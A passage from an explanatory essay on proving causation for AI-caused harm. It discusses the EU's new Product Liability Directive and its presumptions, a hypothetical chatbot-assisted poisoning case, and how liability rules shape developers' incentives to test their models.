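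The reasons for the older exceptions may also not apply to AI cases. An expert can often replay a logged conversation with a model, while asbestos exposure leaves no such record. A plaintiff who could have run the model and chose not to has a weak claim to a relaxed burden of proof. Scientists also had good evidence that DES and asbestos could cause the diseases in those cases, whereas it is still disputed whether chatbots can cause suicide.

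These objections are strongest against a rule that lets a plaintiff win by proving only carelessness. They are weaker when she has a log and a replay and lacks only a precise estimate of what one person would have done. Nobody can supply that estimate, so it makes sense to leave the question to a jury.

### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union has written its exceptions to the usual burden of proof into legislation. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), most of them European Commission researchers, made the technical case for this in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*. They considered what an expert could prove in cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. They concluded that AI's opacity and unpredictability would still make causation hard to prove, and that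 the law should lighten the victim's burden.

Ramakrishnan thinks opacity is a smaller problem. He argues that courts decide cases about human error without understanding the brain, and that they can judge a company by its policies and its product's record. Replay supports his view because it doesn't require understanding how the model works.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) revises the rules on defective products. The rules cover software, so a claimant does not have to argue that a chatbot is a product. They also cover medically recognised psychological harm, as well as death and physical injury. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

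The Directive keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but it provides several ways to lower or shift that burden.

Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when it is a database of model outputs. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the claimant, presumably including the rest of her daughter's messages.

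The court must presume that the product is defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

None of these presumptions covers causation, and a claimant who relies on a malfunction must first prove that it caused her injury. Under a separate provision, courts presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".

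A broader provision covers the defect, the causal link or both. It applies if the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely but, even after disclosure, still faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical complexity.

That may add little in a country where the civil standard is already "more likely than not", unless courts read "likely" as a lower standard. It could matter more in Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

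The Directive also prevents a company from reducing its liability because a third party helped cause the damage. That would help the commuter, since the attacker is a third party. The Directive does allow a reduction if the injured person was also at fault, and a developer might argue for one in a suicide case.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had draft laws, and seven had taken early steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

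Germany has since joined the first group. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. It adds that, as of 4 December, Austria had consulted on a draft but had not yet put a government bill before parliament. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, although it is outside the EU.

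If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she may have a claim against the state.

National laws implementing the Directive may also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier to use. The Directive does not expressly allow countries to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether the less demanding wording is lawful.

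The new rules apply only to products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so a developer may argue that the old rules govern a chatbot it released in November 2026. If the developer has since updated the chatbot heavily, the claimant can reply that it is now a different product.

The German industry federation BDI argues that the new rules shift a balanced system against manufacturers and invite abusive claims, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026). The BDI wants courts to read the provisions narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly.

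A proposed companion law on AI would have made causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing them back.

### How both sides could use an evaluation

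Suppose the poisoning happens in a German station in 2027, and the attacker used a chatbot that its developer released in Germany that January. The commuter has a police copy of the conversation and a published tendency test in which the chatbot answered one in ten dangerous requests about poisons. Together, these should make her claim plausible enough for a court to order disclosure.

She asks for the server logs, the records of which version was running, and the developer's pre-release tests. It is less clear whether she could make the developer run the old model again, because the Directive covers evidence the defendant already has.

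To prove the defect, she compares the chatbot with and without the missing filter. In the earlier invented example, the filter cut dangerous replies from one in ten to one in a thousand. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's highest court that a pacemaker from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. By analogy, a high rate of dangerous replies could show a defect even if nobody can reproduce the reply that the attacker received. Under the Directive, she could not prove the defect only by showing that the developer later released a safer version.

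She then argues that a poisoning is typical of the harm that follows from a missing poison filter. Her uplift trial comparing the model with the safeguarded version supports this. If the judge agrees, the law presumes the causal link, and she does not have to prove that this attacker would have failed with the filter in place.

If the judge disagrees, the claimant can try the broader provision, which requires her to show that the causal link is likely and that proving it is excessively difficult. The trial's figures are some evidence that the link is likely, since they imply a probability of causation of at least 53 per cent for someone like the volunteers. Proof might be excessively difficult because, for example, the attacker wiped his laptop.

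The developer's best rebuttal would be to replay the conversation with and without the filter. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous instructions in 150 of 200 runs as released and in 146 of 200 with the filter on. The filter would then have made little difference to this conversation, even though it blocks most dangerous requests. The developer could also offer evidence that the attacker already had the same instructions from a book.

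German procedure generally requires a defendant to prove the opposite of what the law presumes, not merely to raise doubt. The laboratory trial described earlier is too imprecise to prove either uplift or its absence. The commuter in California and the developer in Germany could therefore each lose with that trial as evidence.

### How causation rules affect testing

If evaluation results help plaintiffs, a company has a reason not to run evaluations. Ramakrishnan argues that a record of careful testing can show reasonable care, but can also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars face similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test or report. He thinks AI companies face much weaker regulatory pressure, even though the public depends heavily on them to discover what their models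 can do.

A calculation shows how the burden of proof affects this choice. Suppose a developer will release its model whatever a test finds, and thinks the test has a 20 per cent chance of revealing a danger. The table gives invented chances that a plaintiff would win a later lawsuit.

| Who must prove causation | No test | Test finds danger | Test finds none | Average if the developer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
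| Plaintiff | 10% | 60% | 5% | 16% |
| Developer | 50% | 80% | 10% | 24% |

Testing raises the developer's expected risk of losing from 10 to 16 per cent when the plaintiff has the burden of proving causation, but lowers it from 50 to 24 per cent when the developer has the burden, because a developer without results has no evidence to rebut the presumption. The calculation leaves out the lawsuits a company can avoid by fixing the dangers it finds, which is the best reason to test.

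Ramakrishnan's account of the courts suggests both a reason for developers to investigate dangers and a reason not to. A developer gains less from ignorance if missing evidence no longer defeats the plaintiff's claim. But if judges are most lenient toward plaintiffs when carelessness is obvious, an internal report of a known danger becomes even more damaging.

The Directive has a similar gap. A company that hides its results risks a presumption that its product is defective, but it cannot disclose results it never produced.

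The same problem arises when developers choose how to release a model. When people run an open-weight model privately, the developer has no log to disclose, so requiring claimants to prove causation can benefit developers who choose the riskier kind of release.

Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence law, a company that publishes weights without good reason risks a finding that the release was careless. Strict liability doesn't create that risk, because it doesn't depend on whether the company was careless. A court could also apply the reasoning in *Haft* and treat missing logs like the missing lifeguard, but only if the company had a duty to keep logs. That duty is far from obvious, because publishing weights has real benefits for research and privacy.

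### Proposals to protect testing

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, or count doing so as evidence of reasonable care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, so that records of carelessness would matter less. Ramakrishnan, writing alone two years later, thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because evidence of fault would still affect punitive damages and companies would have even more to gain from a lack of evidence on causation.

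He also considers making a developer that loses a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or disclose it, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such evaluators. Another proposal would penalise a developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company used. The omission would only have to be *plausibly* a but-for cause, a lower standard than plaintiffs normally face.

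Extra damages would discourage companies from staying ignorant only if somebody sues and wins, and a company that has avoided producing evidence of causation may expect to win. Ramakrishnan himself doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before harm occurs, and to give government officials or independent firms the power to check the developers' work.

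A legal duty to test models seems the best answer to the testing problem, because a company then can't lawfully avoid creating the evidence. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but those evaluations may not include a test relevant to a particular injury.

Independent evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and staff many evaluation organisations, and may still own shares in those companies. Evaluators could also lose access to developers' models if they write a critical report. A legal right of access would remove that threat, and rules on shareholdings could address the financial conflict. If the law also required evaluators to keep their results and the exact model version they tested, a plaintiff would have evidence that neither side had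 created for her case.
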